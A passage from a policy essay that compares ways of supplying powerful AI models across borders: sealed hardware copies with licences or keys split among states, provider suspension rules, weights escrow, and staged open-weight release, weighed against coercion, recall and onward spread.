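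If renewal requires signatures, an absent state also counts as a refusal, so a change of government or a lost courier could help to stop a model that nobody wanted to stop. The holders would also need the same three-vote rule for firmware updates, since anyone able to change the machine's software without the others could change the voting rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months or stop working, which would make control of updates as important as control of licences.

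Some of the attacks that Anthropic described were over in less than two days, and three governments will seldom agree within hours. A treaty could let the provider suspend the model alone for ten days, after which it would restart unless three holders objected. The treaty could limit misuse of this power by barring repeated suspensions over the same complaint. Ten days without the model would then cost the tax authority at most about €2.7 million (€100 million × 10/365). A suspension wouldn't stop an isolated copy, because it works only on machines that receive the order.

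Petrie and colleagues leave open who should set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of their study, considers a harsher version in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power, but would not be expected to do so regularly. The purpose is to give lagging states some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. That could make coercion more evenly balanced among great powers, but a small state outside the blocs would gain nothing, and several governments instead of one could switch off its machines.

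*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes combining hardware checks with an international body modelled loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Gomes worries mainly that restrictions without a decent alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. This is a good argument for offering recipients something like a sealed copy, but the design is limited because a state that dislikes the terms can download an open-weight model and run it on older chips without such controls.

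### Weights in escrow

Companies that depend on a small software supplier often protect themselves with escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who hands it over if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. A model provider could likewise sell hosted access and deposit the weights with an agent outside the reach of the provider's government. The agent would deliver the weights to the recipient only if the provider cut off access without good cause.

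Suppose this takes three months and the tax authority already has suitable machines. It would lose 10 by using the weaker alternative during those months, and pay 10 to switch to it and perhaps another 10 to install its own copy. Its loss would fall from 50 to 30 in the first year and from 40 to zero in each later year. The provider would also permanently lose control of the weights, so it would have much less reason to make the threat.

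Escrow then depends on how the agent decides what counts as good cause. The US government's letter of June 2026 gave no details of its security concern, so an agent would have had to judge the danger without them. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 less than three weeks later, when the agent would barely have reached a decision. Escrow therefore offers little protection against short interruptions and is better suited to a lasting loss of access.

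The agent can later correct a mistaken decision to keep the weights, but nobody can undo a mistaken delivery. A careful agent will therefore tend to wait, which weakens the protection the recipient is paying for. A recipient that would rather have the weights than the service also has a motive to provoke a cut-off that looks unjustified. Delivering a sealed copy instead of readable weights would reduce both problems, because even a mistaken delivery would not let the recipient spread the model or strip its safeguards.

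The agent is also one more place where somebody could steal the weights. It can deliver only what the provider has deposited, so a provider planning to pressure a recipient could first stop depositing new versions.

The closest real case is in cloud software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if a court forced the company to suspend its services. It also promised to fight in court any government order to suspend cloud operations in Europe. A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, two of the company's senior managers in Europe, reported that this second promise was now binding in contracts with European governments, and that Microsoft had arranged a partnership with the German company Delos Cloud to keep services running in a crisis. Their progress report doesn't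 mention the Swiss repository, so it is unclear how far that part has progressed.

Microsoft's plan would let the partners act after a court order against the company, the situation a foreign government fears most. But the partners would still need to run an enormous cloud service from someone else's code, without having maintained it alone before. Weights are easier to take over because a single file holds the finished model. However, a government might treat depositing a powerful model's weights abroad as an export and forbid it, so the deposit would need that government's consent before any dispute began.

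### Hosting first, publishing later

Staged release allows recall and control over spread while the model is hosted, and meets the third aim, freedom from coercion, only after publication. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* traces the idea to several earlier proposals, including one by Seger and colleagues, who recommended staged release and restricted access as alternatives to unrestricted release of the most capable models. Under MAIAM's own scheme, regulators rather than developers would decide who may use which models, and the public could never download the strongest ones.

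Delaying release for short periods is already common. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and published it the following month. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. OpenAI could use the delay to decide whether it could accept that outcome, but not to prevent it.

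A provider could make staged release routine by publishing each model when its successor arrives. In the earlier example, a tax authority that lost hosted access to both the successor and the old model was 80 worse off in the first year. If the provider has published the old model, the loss is 40: 130 for the successor, minus 100 for the old model, plus 10 to switch. The provider can still sell access to the better model, and the recipient's fallback improves with every release. This is probably the simplest way to reduce coercion, and it needs no special hardware.

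An escrow agent could make the promise to publish easier to believe by holding the weights from the start and releasing them on a fixed date unless, for example, three of five states found the model too dangerous. The plan would still be unsuitable for a model that will be dangerous even when its successor arrives, such as one that gives real help with biological weapons.

### The designs against the three aims

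| Design | No coercion | Working recall | No onward spread | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy that needs no renewal | Yes, for that version | No | Yes, while the seal holds | On sale, but not secure against a determined owner |
| Sealed copy with a licence from the provider | No, though the recipient gets notice | Yes, after a delay | Yes, while the seal holds | Proposed |
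| Sealed copy with keys split among states | Yes, unless enough holders side with the provider | Yes, unless enough holders side with the recipient | Yes, while the seal holds | Proposed |
| Escrow | Partly, after a ruling | Until the agent hands over readable weights | Until the agent hands over readable weights | Established for software; Microsoft has promised a version for its cloud |
| Staged release | Only after publication | Only before publication | Only before publication | In use |

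A sealed copy with split keys comes closest to meeting all three aims, but it depends on hardware that can't yet withstand an attack by a state. For now, a recipient that fears being cut off and a provider that fears further spread can agree on a sealed copy that needs no renewal, if the provider trusts the recipient itself and is willing to give up the ability to recall the copy. Providers have already accepted such terms for the US military.

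The two sides are also harmed by different failures. A recipient loses its model if three key-holders turn against it. If the seal breaks, the provider can no longer recall the model or control its spread, while the recipient loses nothing and may gain a readable copy. A state that believes its engineers can open the machine will therefore accept almost any voting rule, so a provider can't treat a recipient's willingness to sign as evidence that it will keep the agreement.
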